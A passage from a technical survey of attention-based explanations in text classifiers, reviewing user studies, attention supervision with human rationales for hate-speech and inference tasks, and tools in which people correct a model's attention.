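A better test asks people to predict the classifier's output. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe explanation as communication, which succeeds if a person who sees only the explanation guesses the classifier's label. They extracted five words from each of 200 film reviews and four words from the first sentence of each of 200 sentence pairs. Two people saw these words in shuffled order and guessed the label. For the pairs, they also saw the whole second sentence. The table shows the percentage of their guesses that matched the classifier's label and the percentage that matched the true label.

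| Source of the words | Reviews, classifier's label | Reviews, true label | Pairs, classifier's label | Pairs, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 73.50 | 73.00 | 65.75 | 76.75 |
| Erasure | 89.25 | 86.25 | 72.50 | 83.50 |
| Attention | 89.25 | 88.25 | 72.00 | 82.75 |

Attention did much better than gradients and about as well as erasure. But this version of erasure repeatedly removes the word with the most attention, so its similar result is not independent support for attention.

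The columns for sentence pairs show a problem with the test. When people were shown words selected by attention, their answers matched the true label almost 11 points more often than they matched the classifier's label. They were apparently working out the right answer instead of predicting the classifier's. The film reviews hardly distinguish between the two, because the classifier is right about 92 per cent of the time on them. A word such as "excellent" will communicate "positive" even if the classifier relied on something else. Treviso and Martins therefore treat successful communication as a measure of how plausible an explanation is.

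They also trained an explainer together with a simulated reader. For reviews, people shown an average of only 2.7 words matched the classifier's prediction 96.75 per cent of the time. For sentence pairs, the match fell to 58 per cent. But this explainer sometimes had access to the classifier's prediction when choosing words, so it could pick words that merely signalled the label. The researchers tried to prevent this by banning common function words and training the explainer to reproduce the classifier's internal values.

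Guessing the right answer without understanding the classifier is harder when the task is to change its output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), people edited texts to lower a classifier's confidence. They saw highlights while practising but not during the test. For a simple model with one coefficient per word, seeing the coefficients helped. For BERT, popular explanations of single predictions gave no advantage over no explanation. A list of word weights did help; it came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT and described BERT's general behaviour.

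### Noticing errors

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested directly whether attention maps help people detect a model's errors, although the model answered questions about pictures rather than classifying text. People saw a picture and a question and judged whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 57.18 per cent of the time without an attention map and 56.87 per cent with one. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly.

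*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports a much larger experiment, on text. Participants read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussions and chose which of four ranges contained the share of people who would call each comment toxic. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier had got wrong, so its accuracy on the 48 comments was only 37.5 per cent. Each row of the table comes from 80 participants.

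| Help shown | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.276 | 10.16 |
| Highlights only | 0.514 | 0.353 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.525 | 0.315 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.337 | 9.95 |

Showing highlights alongside the prediction saved people about two seconds per comment but did not help them overrule wrong predictions. Highlights without the prediction made people miss more toxic comments, probably because they paid less attention to the unhighlighted text. Highlighting words from a fixed list of toxic terms worked about as well as highlighting the words the classifier selected.

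These highlights came from hard attention, not softmax weights. One network selects words, and a second classifies the text from those words alone. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that graded shading might have been more informative, but hard attention, unlike ordinary attention weights, guarantees that the classifier used no unselected words. Faithful highlights may be necessary but not sufficient for catching errors, because they show which words the classifier used but not whether it judged them correctly.

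Highlights that look good can still do harm. In a study of explanations in question answering, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) found signs that helpful explanations supporting a wrong prediction can lower people's performance.

Among studies of ordinary attention weights on text, the closest to a search for faults is by Pruthi and colleagues, whose classifier had a known one. It read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, and it relied partly on gender. The BiLSTM version was 96.4 per cent accurate, but only 93.3 per cent when the researchers removed the gender clues. They trained another version with an added penalty

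−λ ln(1 − g)

where g is the total attention on gender words such as "Ms." and "she". With half the attention on these words, the penalty is 0.69λ, and it approaches zero as g does. At λ = 0.1, their share of the attention fell from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent.

Three graduate students looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each network and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66 per cent of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the penalised attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the original attention 3.00 and the penalised attention 2.67. An adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender, but the students rated its odd highlights only 1.00.

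The original heatmaps exposed the bias because they shaded words that are no reason to call someone a physician. The penalised heatmaps kept sensible words such as "medicine", which hid the bias. The study had no group without highlights, and the question directed the students to gender, so the study does not show that they would have found the bias unprompted. Their almost perfect agreement suggests that they answered yes when a gender word was shaded. This reveals bias only if the shading is faithful, and the students rated the misleading highlights almost as highly as the original ones.

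## Training attention to match the words people mark

The words people mark are a poor test of a heatmap's faithfulness, but they can serve as training data. Attention supervision adds a penalty to a classifier's training loss, and the penalty grows as the attention weights get further from the marked words. Researchers who use it want heatmaps that make sense to readers, and some also want a classifier that reaches its labels for reasons people would accept. The training does change the heatmaps, but it is harder to establish whether it changes the reasons too, because many studies judge the result mainly by how well the heatmaps agree with more marks of the same kind.

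### From marks to a training loss

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hate speech, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. The average post has 23 words, of which they highlighted about five.

Mathew and colleagues converted several people's yes-or-no marks into target attention weights, which must sum to 1. They gave each word the fraction of annotators who had marked it, then applied a softmax set to concentrate the weight on the marked words. Normal posts have no marks, so their target was equal weight on every word. Other researchers count a word as marked only if at least half of the annotators marked it.

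Training then minimises a joint loss:

L = L_label + λ · L_align

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels, L_align is the distance between the attention weights and the target, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Suppose someone has marked "dreadful" in "Dreadful little film", so the target is (1, 0, 0), and L_align is the sum of the squared differences. Attention weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give an L_align of 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 1.46, while weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give 0.06. Training therefore moves weight from "film" to "dreadful", as long as this does not raise L_label by more than it lowers λL_align. Once trained, the classifier can label new text that nobody has marked.

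In a transformer, the designer must also choose which attention weights to supervise. The usual choice is the classification token's row, but the smaller BERT model has one such row in each of its 144 heads. Mathew and colleagues supervised the last layer, and later studies supervised one or three heads. The penalty does not directly constrain the remaining heads.

### Marked words and useful weights

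Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) found in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* that marked words make a mediocre target for attention. They trained classifiers on 200 hotel reviews with rationales for each of three aspects (location, cleanliness and service). For comparison, they trained a classifier on a much larger set of labelled reviews and called its attention weights "oracle" attention. The rationales were far from the oracle attention, with an average cosine distance of 0.52 to 0.59 (0 means the same direction and 1 means no overlap). One reason is that a rationale gives every marked word the same importance. If someone marks "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean", then "but" and "was" count as much as "cleanest".

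Bao and colleagues therefore trained a network to translate rationales into attention weights, using plentiful beer reviews and rationales that another model had generated. For each word, the network received the hidden state, whether the word was marked, and how often it was marked in other reviews. It learned to reproduce the attention weights of a classifier trained on the beer reviews. An extra training term made the hidden states of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the translation would also work for hotels. On hotel reviews, the distance between the translated weights and the oracle attention was only 0.24 to 0.31.

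The table shows the accuracy of the hotel classifiers, in per cent.

| Attention target in training | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Human rationales | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Translated rationales | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
| Oracle attention | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

Using the rationales directly raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average and lowered it for service, whereas translating them first raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Marking rationales roughly doubles the cost of annotation, but a classifier trained without them needed 800 to 3,100 labelled reviews to match the accuracy of one trained on 200 reviews with translated rationales. The extra annotation is therefore worthwhile, although the method also used tens of thousands of labelled beer reviews. These results concern only accuracy. The oracle attention consists of another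 classifier's weights, so closeness to it is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Supervised attention for hate speech

Later work put more emphasis on the explanations. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Strout, Zhang and Mooney, which found that supervised attention gave better explanations than ordinary attention. That result rests on judgements of quality, so it concerns plausibility. Mathew and colleagues also ran deletion tests, so their data are better suited to testing for an effect on faithfulness. Eilertsen and colleagues used the same data to test a new method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA).

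The table compares attention heatmaps from five classifiers. For each text, IoU (intersection over union) is the number of words that were both highlighted by attention and marked by people, divided by the number that were highlighted, marked or both. A text counts as a match if its IoU exceeds 0.5, and IoU F1 summarises the matches. Token F1 compares the highlighted words with the marked words individually.

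| Classifier | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiLSTM, supervised | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, last layer supervised | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

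In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, supervision brought the BiLSTM's attention closer to the words people had marked but moved BERT's further away. It also worsened sufficiency (lower is better) in both models. They had chosen λ = 100 because it gave the best labels, not the best explanations. For the supervised BERT, LIME's heatmap was much more faithful than the attention heatmap, and scored 0.500 on comprehensiveness and 0.004 on sufficiency. Raising λ improved plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness.

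SRA applies its penalty to a single attention head, head 7 of layer 8. Both numbers count from zero, so this is the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. The loss is

L = L_label + α · (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − rₜ)²

where aₜ is the classification token's attention to token t, and rₜ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked that token and 0 otherwise. Eilertsen and colleagues set α to 10 and applied the second term only to offensive and hateful posts with rationales.

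If people marked five words, this loss sets a target weight of 1 for each, although all the weights together sum to 1. The sum of squared errors is lowest, at 3.2, when the head puts 0.2 on each marked word. It is 4 when all the weight is on one marked word, and 6 when all of it is on an unmarked word. Moving all the weight from an unmarked word to a marked one therefore lowers the sum by 2, while spreading it across all five marked words lowers it by only another 0.8. This may help to explain why 94 per cent of the tokens that SRA highlights are ones people marked, while it misses 42 per cent of the marked tokens.

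Supervision raised the head's IoU F1 from 0.019 to 0.539, a large gain in plausibility. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.222. The choice of head hardly mattered. Supervising any layer from 6 to 11 gave between 0.523 and 0.541, and supervising any one of the twelve heads in layer 8 gave between 0.528 and 0.551. Varying α from 0 to 100 left the classifier's F1 between 0.669 and 0.694, with no clear trend. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that almost any head can learn to tag the words people mark while the rest of the network classifies much as before.

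Eilertsen and colleagues also claim that SRA's explanations are more faithful, but the deletion scores do not support this. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 for ordinary BERT attention to −0.013, meaning the classifier was slightly more confident when given only the highlighted words. But comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417. They describe SRA as competitive with or better than other attention-based methods, yet its comprehensiveness is the lowest of the four BERT attention heatmaps in their comparison.

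The comparison is partly unfair to SRA. Mathew and colleagues removed five words from each post, and SRA probably highlights fewer, since its precision is high and its recall is low. Removing fewer words usually lowers comprehensiveness, and keeping fewer makes it harder to get good sufficiency. The fall of 0.030 is also only about 1.5 times SRA's standard deviation across random seeds (0.019), so part of it may be due to chance.

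On the other hand, good sufficiency is easy to achieve here because many of the marked words are slurs, and a slur alone will lead almost any hate-speech classifier to the right label, whether or not the classifier relied on it in the full post. The baseline figures also come from Mathew and colleagues' classifier, with attention from a different layer. When Eilertsen and colleagues vary α, they report accuracy, overlap and fairness but not deletion scores, so their results don't isolate the effect of supervision on faithfulness. The evidence suggests that the supervised heatmap is far more plausible than one from ordinary BERT attention and about as faithful.

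On Portuguese data, SRA trailed the post-hoc methods in comprehensiveness by much more. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. SRA scored 0.716 for overlap, compared with 0.660 for SHAP on an ordinary classifier built on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.454, compared with 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME. SHAP and LIME explained a different classifier, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the classifiers would have to differ greatly to account for a gap that large.

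One English example shows that a heatmap can improve more than the prediction does. The post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and annotators labelled it hate speech. Ordinary BERT's attention was scattered over neutral words, whereas that of SRA, the supervised classifier, fell on the metaphor. BERT gave hate speech a probability of 7 per cent and SRA gave it 39 per cent, but both still labelled the post offensive rather than hate speech.

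### Disagreement among annotators

A majority vote hides how much annotators differ. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on the Portuguese comments. For one post about immigration, two annotators chose hate speech and marked words such as "illegal" and "islamic". The third chose offensive and also marked "refugees" and "idiot". A classifier trained on the majority's marks highlights the narrower set, and a reader may mistake the majority's reasons for the classifier's.

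Labels are also disputed. Eilertsen and colleagues had two researchers review the test posts that SRA seemed to misclassify, and they found 335 with questionable labels. Leaving these out raised the classifier's F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But the researchers reviewed only apparent errors, so leaving out the posts they questioned could hardly have lowered the score.

Muscato and colleagues trained SRA with several kinds of target. The graded target in this table is the share of annotators who marked each word, and the classifier trained with it also learned from graded labels.

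| Words in the target | English, IoU F1 | English, comprehensiveness | Portuguese, IoU F1 | Portuguese, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.539 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.454 |
| Marked by anyone | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.321 | 0.259 |
| Randomly sampled | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.268 |
| Graded | 0.530 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.388 |

Surprisingly, attention trained on random words in the third row matches people's marks as well as attention trained on the marks themselves. This would make the marks seem superfluous if the random words came from the whole post, but they can hardly have been drawn that way. Muscato and colleagues describe them only as randomly sampled tokens, without giving their number or the set they came from. Suppose people marked five words of a 23-word post and a heatmap highlights five at random. On average the two sets share about one word, and their IoU exceeds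 0.5 in only one post out of 370. A head trained on words drawn at random from the whole post could not learn which words people mark, so it could not reach 0.557.

The most likely explanation is that the sample came from words that at least one annotator had marked. The random rationales would then be human rationales with some words missing, so a similar score would be unsurprising. It would show that supervision still works when some marks are missing, but not that it works without any human marks.

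In the Portuguese column, the fall from 0.716 to 0.373 is weak evidence that random marks do harm, because the rows seem to differ in more than the choice of words. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the annotators marked it. With two annotators, as in the Portuguese data, this rule keeps every word that either of them marked, so the first two rows should have nearly the same target, yet they score 0.716 and 0.321. Something else must differ, unless the rule worked differently in practice. The first row matches figures that Eilertsen and colleagues had already published as averages over five seeds, while the new versions used a single seed. On the English data, the best new versions also averaged attention over all positions instead of taking the classification token's row.

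Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 explanations, partly for faithfulness. The raters had to use the text, the label and the highlights to guess what had influenced the classifier. Their faithfulness ratings therefore measured plausibility, and the raters often disagreed on them.

### Sparse, heuristic and moral targets

Marks are expensive, so Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared them with two cheaper ways to shape attention in BiLSTM classifiers. One needs no marks at all and penalises the entropy of the weights:

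L_align = −Σₜ aₜ log_T aₜ

One heuristic penalises attention that is spread evenly. Its measure of spread is 1 when all T words have equal weight and 0 when one word has all the weight, so the penalty makes heatmaps sparse. The other heuristic favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73 per cent of the marked words in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. For single texts, it weights each word by how often annotators marked it, so it still needs some annotated texts.

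Human marks and sparsity made attention more plausible on all three datasets. The heuristic helped on restaurant reviews and e-SNLI but had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. With too much sparsity, the classifier's F1 on e-SNLI dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example all the attention in one sentence fell on "with".

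Nguyen and colleagues could not make supervision work on the softmax weights, so they applied it to the raw scores after a sigmoid had turned each into a separate number between 0 and 1. Several words can then score close to 1 at once, just as people can mark several words. Attention was less plausible with three or five BiLSTM layers than with one, whichever method they used. They therefore doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible, but SRA's overlap scores show that a supervised BERT head can be. Nguyen and colleagues measured only plausibility, so their comparison does not show whether any of the three methods made the heatmaps more faithful.

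Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, returned to the Portuguese comments with another kind of mark. Experts highlighted the words that express a moral judgement, for example about harm, fairness or loyalty. The penalty applied to BERT's last layer, with a weight of only 0.001. These are the results for detecting hate speech:

| Classifier | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
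|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.534 | 0.819 | 0.011 | 0.138 |
| Multilingual BERT, supervised | 0.541 | 0.837 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| BERTimbau | 0.903 | 0.761 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| BERTimbau, supervised | 0.911 | 0.836 | 0.153 | 0.043 |

Vargas and colleagues report that supervision made BERTimbau's explanations more faithful, but while overlap and sufficiency again improved, comprehensiveness fell. One multilingual classifier was right only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing because half of the comments are offensive. Its heatmaps still agreed with the experts as well as those of a classifier that was right 91 per cent of the time. Overlap on these data is therefore almost no guide to how a classifier reaches its labels.

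In the same paper, supervision had a more favourable effect when BERTimbau had to identify the moral category instead. It raised comprehensiveness from 0.845 to 0.906 and left sufficiency almost unchanged. This is the best sign of increased faithfulness in these studies, but it comes from one classifier on one task. The multilingual classifier's comprehensiveness fell slightly on that task, from 0.642 to 0.630.

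### Targets from the classifier's own behaviour

Supervision can also be generated automatically. Choi and colleagues (2020) masked words to find those that matter little to a classifier, then gradually reduced their attention weights. In *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, Feng, Lin and Ma (2023) object that masked texts are unlike the training data, so masking can exaggerate the importance of minor words. Hase and colleagues had made a similar objection to deletion tests.

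Feng and colleagues add random noise to the word vectors instead. They freeze a trained classifier and look for the largest amount of noise σₜ that each word tolerates, by minimising

‖h̃ − h‖² + ‖ỹ − y‖² − λ Σₜ log σₜ

Here h is the hidden state used for classification, y is the prediction, and h̃ and ỹ are their values with noise. The first two terms keep the classifier's behaviour stable, and the last rewards more noise. Words that tolerate little noise are presumably important. The attention target is softmax(1 − σₜ/σ_max), where σ_max is the largest tolerance in the text. The classifier is then retrained with a KL penalty towards this target, and the cycle can be repeated.

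If the tolerances for "Dreadful little film" are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the target is (0.48, 0.32, 0.20), which is much flatter than the tolerances. The softmax inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no word's target can be more than about 2.7 times another's. In a 20-word text, even a word that decides the label on its own gets a target below 0.13. Noise does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either, because a noisy vector corresponds to no word in the vocabulary.

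Feng and colleagues report gains in accuracy and robustness. Their attention target is based on how much noise on each word disturbs the classifier's prediction, and this difference from human marks is important for explanation. If a classifier relies on "Ward 7" to recognise pneumonia, the target will highlight "Ward 7", whereas a doctor would mark "fever". Noise-based supervision could therefore make a heatmap more faithful, but it would also teach the retrained classifier to keep attending to the ward.

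### When supervision changes the predictions

Suppose the hospital supervises its pneumonia classifier with the doctor's marks. The penalty discourages attention to "Ward 7", but using the ward's name still lowers L_label because the name predicts the label in the training data. The encoder can keep both terms low by copying information about the ward into the hidden state at "fever". The predictions then stay the same, but the heatmap no longer shows that they depend on the ward. Even if the encoder keeps words separate, the model can rely on the ward's name while giving it little attention, because each word contributes its attention weight times its polarity score. A weight of 0.05 with a score of 80 contributes as much as a weight of 0.8 with a score of 5.

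Pruthi and colleagues also supervised attention by penalizing their classifier for attending to gender words. The penalty hid the classifier's reliance on gender instead of removing it.

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) provides the best evidence that supervision can also change what a model relies on. They trained BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with a known shortcut. Classifiers can often predict the answer from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote these sentences left telltale patterns in them. Stacey and colleagues built attention targets from the e-SNLI explanations, using both highlighted words and the words in written explanations. They first supervised each head of the last layer in turn, then got the best results by supervising only the three most promising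 heads.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 seeds. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a classifier gets wrong if it sees only the second sentence. The classifier was not trained on MNLI, HANS or ANLI, and HANS was designed to make common shortcuts fail.

| Test data | Ordinary BERT | Supervised BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
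| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

Accuracy rose on every test set except ANLI, where both versions did no better than guessing among three labels. Stacey and colleagues also ran a control that the hate-speech studies lack, shuffling the target weights within each sentence so that the penalty was just as strong but no longer pointed to the right words. Accuracy then fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50 on SNLI and 78.84 on SNLI-hard, which shows that the gains came from the content of the explanations.

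The larger gain on SNLI-hard suggests that the classifier relied less on the second sentence alone. Even in the layer before the supervised one, where there was no penalty, the first sentence's share of the attention rose from 31 to about 55 per cent. But the reliance on the second sentence seems to have fallen only slightly. Ordinary BERT was 10.4 points less accurate on SNLI-hard than on SNLI as a whole, and the gap for supervised BERT was 10.0 points. Nguyen and colleagues saw performance fall when they supervised a BiLSTM on e-SNLI. They blame the annotation instructions, which left words common to both sentences unmarked.

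The hate-speech studies also tested whether classifiers treat posts that mention particular communities fairly. Mathew and colleagues measured how well BERT separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention a given community. Supervising its attention raised the combined score from 0.762 to 0.807. With SRA, the same measure stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 whatever the value of α. Supervision can change how a classifier treats posts that mention these communities, but a close match between attention and human marks does not guarantee a change.

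Supervision probably changes predictions most when the labels alone do not determine which words the classifier should use. With only 200 hotel reviews, many patterns fit the labels equally well, and good attention targets can steer training towards one that also works on new reviews. When a shortcut predicts the labels almost perfectly in a large training set, the penalty does little to stop the classifier from using it. The hospital would do better to add notes from pneumonia patients on other wards, which make the shortcut less useful. It could also test for the shortcut without relying on the heatmap, by replacing "Ward 7" with "Ward 3" in its test notes and seeing whether the predictions change.

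## Debugging tools in which people correct attention

In most studies of supervised attention, people mark words before training and never see the classifier's heatmaps. A debugging tool instead shows people a trained classifier's heatmaps and asks them to correct what looks wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni survey tools of this general kind and call the approach explanation-based human debugging. They define a bug as anything in the data or the learning process that causes wrong predictions or makes the model learn associations that lead to errors. By this definition, a pneumonia classifier that relies on "Ward 7" has a bug even if it scores well on the hospital's own test notes.

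### Explanation, feedback and update

The tool shows people explanations of the model, people give feedback on them, and the developer uses the feedback to update the model. This loop can run once or many times.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, tried it on a classifier of newsgroup posts. In their dataset, the punctuation habits of particular authors reveal the group they post in, so a classifier can do well without learning much about the topics. Crowd workers saw LIME's word scores for ten predictions and picked out the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier. It generalised better after each of three rounds.

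Deleting words changes the training data. A developer can also change the model's parameters directly or change the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty that pulls attention towards the words people chose. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tests which of these changes suits which task or model.

The survey compares 15 studies in a table. People saw and corrected attention weights in only one of these studies, and the system they were debugging answers questions about tables rather than classifying text. The survey therefore offers no direct evidence about correcting attention in text classifiers.

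### An editor for questions about tables

Cho, Lee and Hwang demonstrated this tool at an ACM conference on information retrieval (*Explanatory and Actionable Debugging for Machine Learning*, 2019). It works on Neural Operator, a network designed to answer questions such as "How many home runs did the catchers hit in total?" from a table of players (Cho, Amplayo and colleagues, *Adversarial TableQA*, 2018).

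Neural Operator works through the question in several steps. At each step it uses attention to pick a column of the table, a comparison word in the question, such as "larger", and a value to compare with. It then scores every cell:

C(j, k) = p(rⱼ) × a(fₖ)

Here p(rⱼ) is the probability of selecting row j, and a(fₖ) is the attention weight of column k at the last step. The trained network keeps the cells that score above 0.5 and prints, counts or adds them, or applies another operation.

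Attention affects the answer more directly here than in a text classifier. A cell's score can't exceed its column's weight, so a column with a weight below 0.5 contributes nothing. The operation also uses the number in the cell, not a hidden state into which an encoder has mixed other cells. The column highlights therefore correctly show which columns could supply the answer, though not why the network chose them. The weights on the question's words are more like those in a text classifier, because they feed a recurrent network that scores the rows.

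Cho and colleagues supervised attention because a network can reach the right answer from the wrong cells. In one of their examples, the correct cells contain 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 14, but several wrong combinations of cells and operations also give 14. When they trained the network on the correct cells as well as the answers, its accuracy on baseball questions rose from about 55 to 80.3 per cent, and the share of questions for which it selected exactly the right cells rose from about 35 to 72.3 per cent.

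The 2019 tool lets people make such corrections by hand. It displays the question and highlights the words and the column with the most attention at each step. In one example, the question is about parties with "a Popular vote larger than 350,512", but the highlight covers only "350". The user drags the edge of the highlight to cover "350,512". The tool saves the new highlight as a training target, and the developer retrains the network with it.

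After this editing, the network selected the right cells for 77.2 per cent of questions, up from 60.9 per cent, and gave the right answer for 75.3 per cent, up from 59.5 per cent. These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting attention alone, because the tool also lets users correct the dataset's labels. The question about the popular vote needed both corrections. Its label was the operation for counting the matching cells, which gives 1, instead of the one for printing the cell's content, 190. In a random sample of 1,000 questions with a single number as the answer, Cho and colleagues found that 37 per cent had wrong labels.

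They cite the same before-and-after figures as evidence for both correcting labels and correcting attention, and they do not report results for a network with only one kind of correction. They also do not say whether they corrected labels in the test set. If they did, the score could have risen without any change in the network.

About 23,000 of the dataset's 81,000 questions call for an operation other than printing a cell. If 37 per cent of those have wrong labels, that is about a tenth of the dataset, so corrected test labels could account for up to roughly 10 or 11 of the 15.8 points gained in answers. The true figure is probably lower, because a wrong operation often still gives the right answer. For example, when only one cell matches, its minimum, maximum and average are the same number.

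A wrong operation also leaves the correct cells unchanged, so correcting operations does not directly explain the gain of 16.3 points in selecting cells. Corrections to the cells themselves probably helped, as they had in the baseball experiment, but by how much is unknown. Cho and colleagues do not report who edited the data, how many edits those people made or how long the editing took, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni enter "not reported" for the participants.

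### Marking words while labelling texts

Two projects use people's marks to guide attention in text classification, though both aim to make labelling more productive rather than to find faults in a finished classifier. *AILA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents an assistant for people who label documents. Its attention network highlights words, and labellers can mark words that deserve more attention. Of the text tools described here, this is the closest to an attention editor, because people respond to highlights the network has produced.

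Kanchinadam, Westpfahl and colleagues (2020), in *Rationale-based Human-in-the-Loop via Supervised Attention*, combined rationales with active learning, in which the classifier's own uncertainty determines which text a person labels next. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

μ(x) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the predicted probability of label c. A text with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.69, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.20, so a person would see the undecided text first. That person gives the label and highlights the reason for it. The developer then retrains the network with a penalty on its attention and selects the next texts.

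Their network separately encodes each word of a short text, or each sentence of a long one, as a vector. It computes the weights with a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so several sentences can have high weights. No encoder mixes the vectors, so one of the main reasons for doubting heatmaps does not apply, although the weights still have no sign.

Kanchinadam and colleagues simulated the loop on film reviews, insurance claims and short factual questions (TREC). They started with 5 per cent of the labels and added 2 per cent in each round. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent; random guessing would score 50. Each cell gives the result with 5 per cent of the labels, then with 50 per cent.

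| Dataset | Attention, no marks | Attention trained on marks | Linear model, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 22,000 reviews | 90.5 / 94.5 | 91.2 / 95.2 | 58.3 / 85.7 |
| IMDB, 2,000 reviews | 71.6 / 83.1 | 80.8 / 92.1 | 47.5 / 74.2 |
| Insurance claims | 44.8 / 69.7 | 78.7 / 79.2 | 69.5 / 81.7 |
| TREC questions | 50.2 / 79.4 | 74.7 / 86.9 | 74.4 / 92.7 |

The marks helped most where labels were scarce and hardly at all on the large set of reviews. The jump from 44.8 to 78.7 on the insurance claims is large partly because the network without marks did no better than guessing. A plain linear model without marks reached 69.5 on the same claims. With 20 per cent of the labels, the linear model was slightly ahead of the network with marks, by 77.9 to 77.6. The comparison is based on the number of labelled texts, not working time. Kanchinadam and colleagues consider highlighting a small extra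 effort but do not report how long it took.

Their experiment doesn't test debugging, because annotators marked the texts beforehand and did not respond to the network's attention. The researchers inspected the three sentences with the most attention in one review and found some overlap with the human marks, which is evidence of plausibility. They did not delete highlighted sentences to see whether the predictions changed.

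Attention editors for text still seem rare. Carvallo and colleagues included feedback on highlighted words in their interface for medical abstracts, but their study used it to compare displays, not to correct the classifier. *KeySI* (2026) presents a tool for exploring collections of text. People use keywords to adjust the embeddings, the vectors that represent the texts, so the correction doesn't involve attention.

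### Choosing which weights to show

A heatmap explains one prediction, and nobody can inspect the heatmaps of 20,000 texts, many of which will need no correction. Heo, Park and colleagues therefore looked for ways to put the most useful cases first in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* (2020). Their data were medical check-ups, house sales and body positions during squats, but an attention editor for text also needs a way to choose which cases to show first.

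They ranked training examples in two ways. An influence score estimates how removing the example from training would change the errors on badly predicted validation examples. An uncertainty score measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, and it is cheaper to compute. Within an example, they ranked the individual attention weights by a counterfactual score, among other measures:

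ψ = ŷ − ŷ₀

where ŷ is the prediction and ŷ₀ is the prediction after setting that weight to zero. A person correcting a patient's record would first see the measurements whose weights change the prediction most.

For predicting heart failure, 100 annotated examples selected by influence improved the network about as much as 400 random ones. People also responded faster when the tool ranked the measurements. Heo and colleagues recommend the counterfactual score for ranking weights, but its advantage over the other measures was usually smaller than the variation between runs. A modified version of AILA's method did worse than their own on their medical data. They attribute this to overfitting on the few corrections available.

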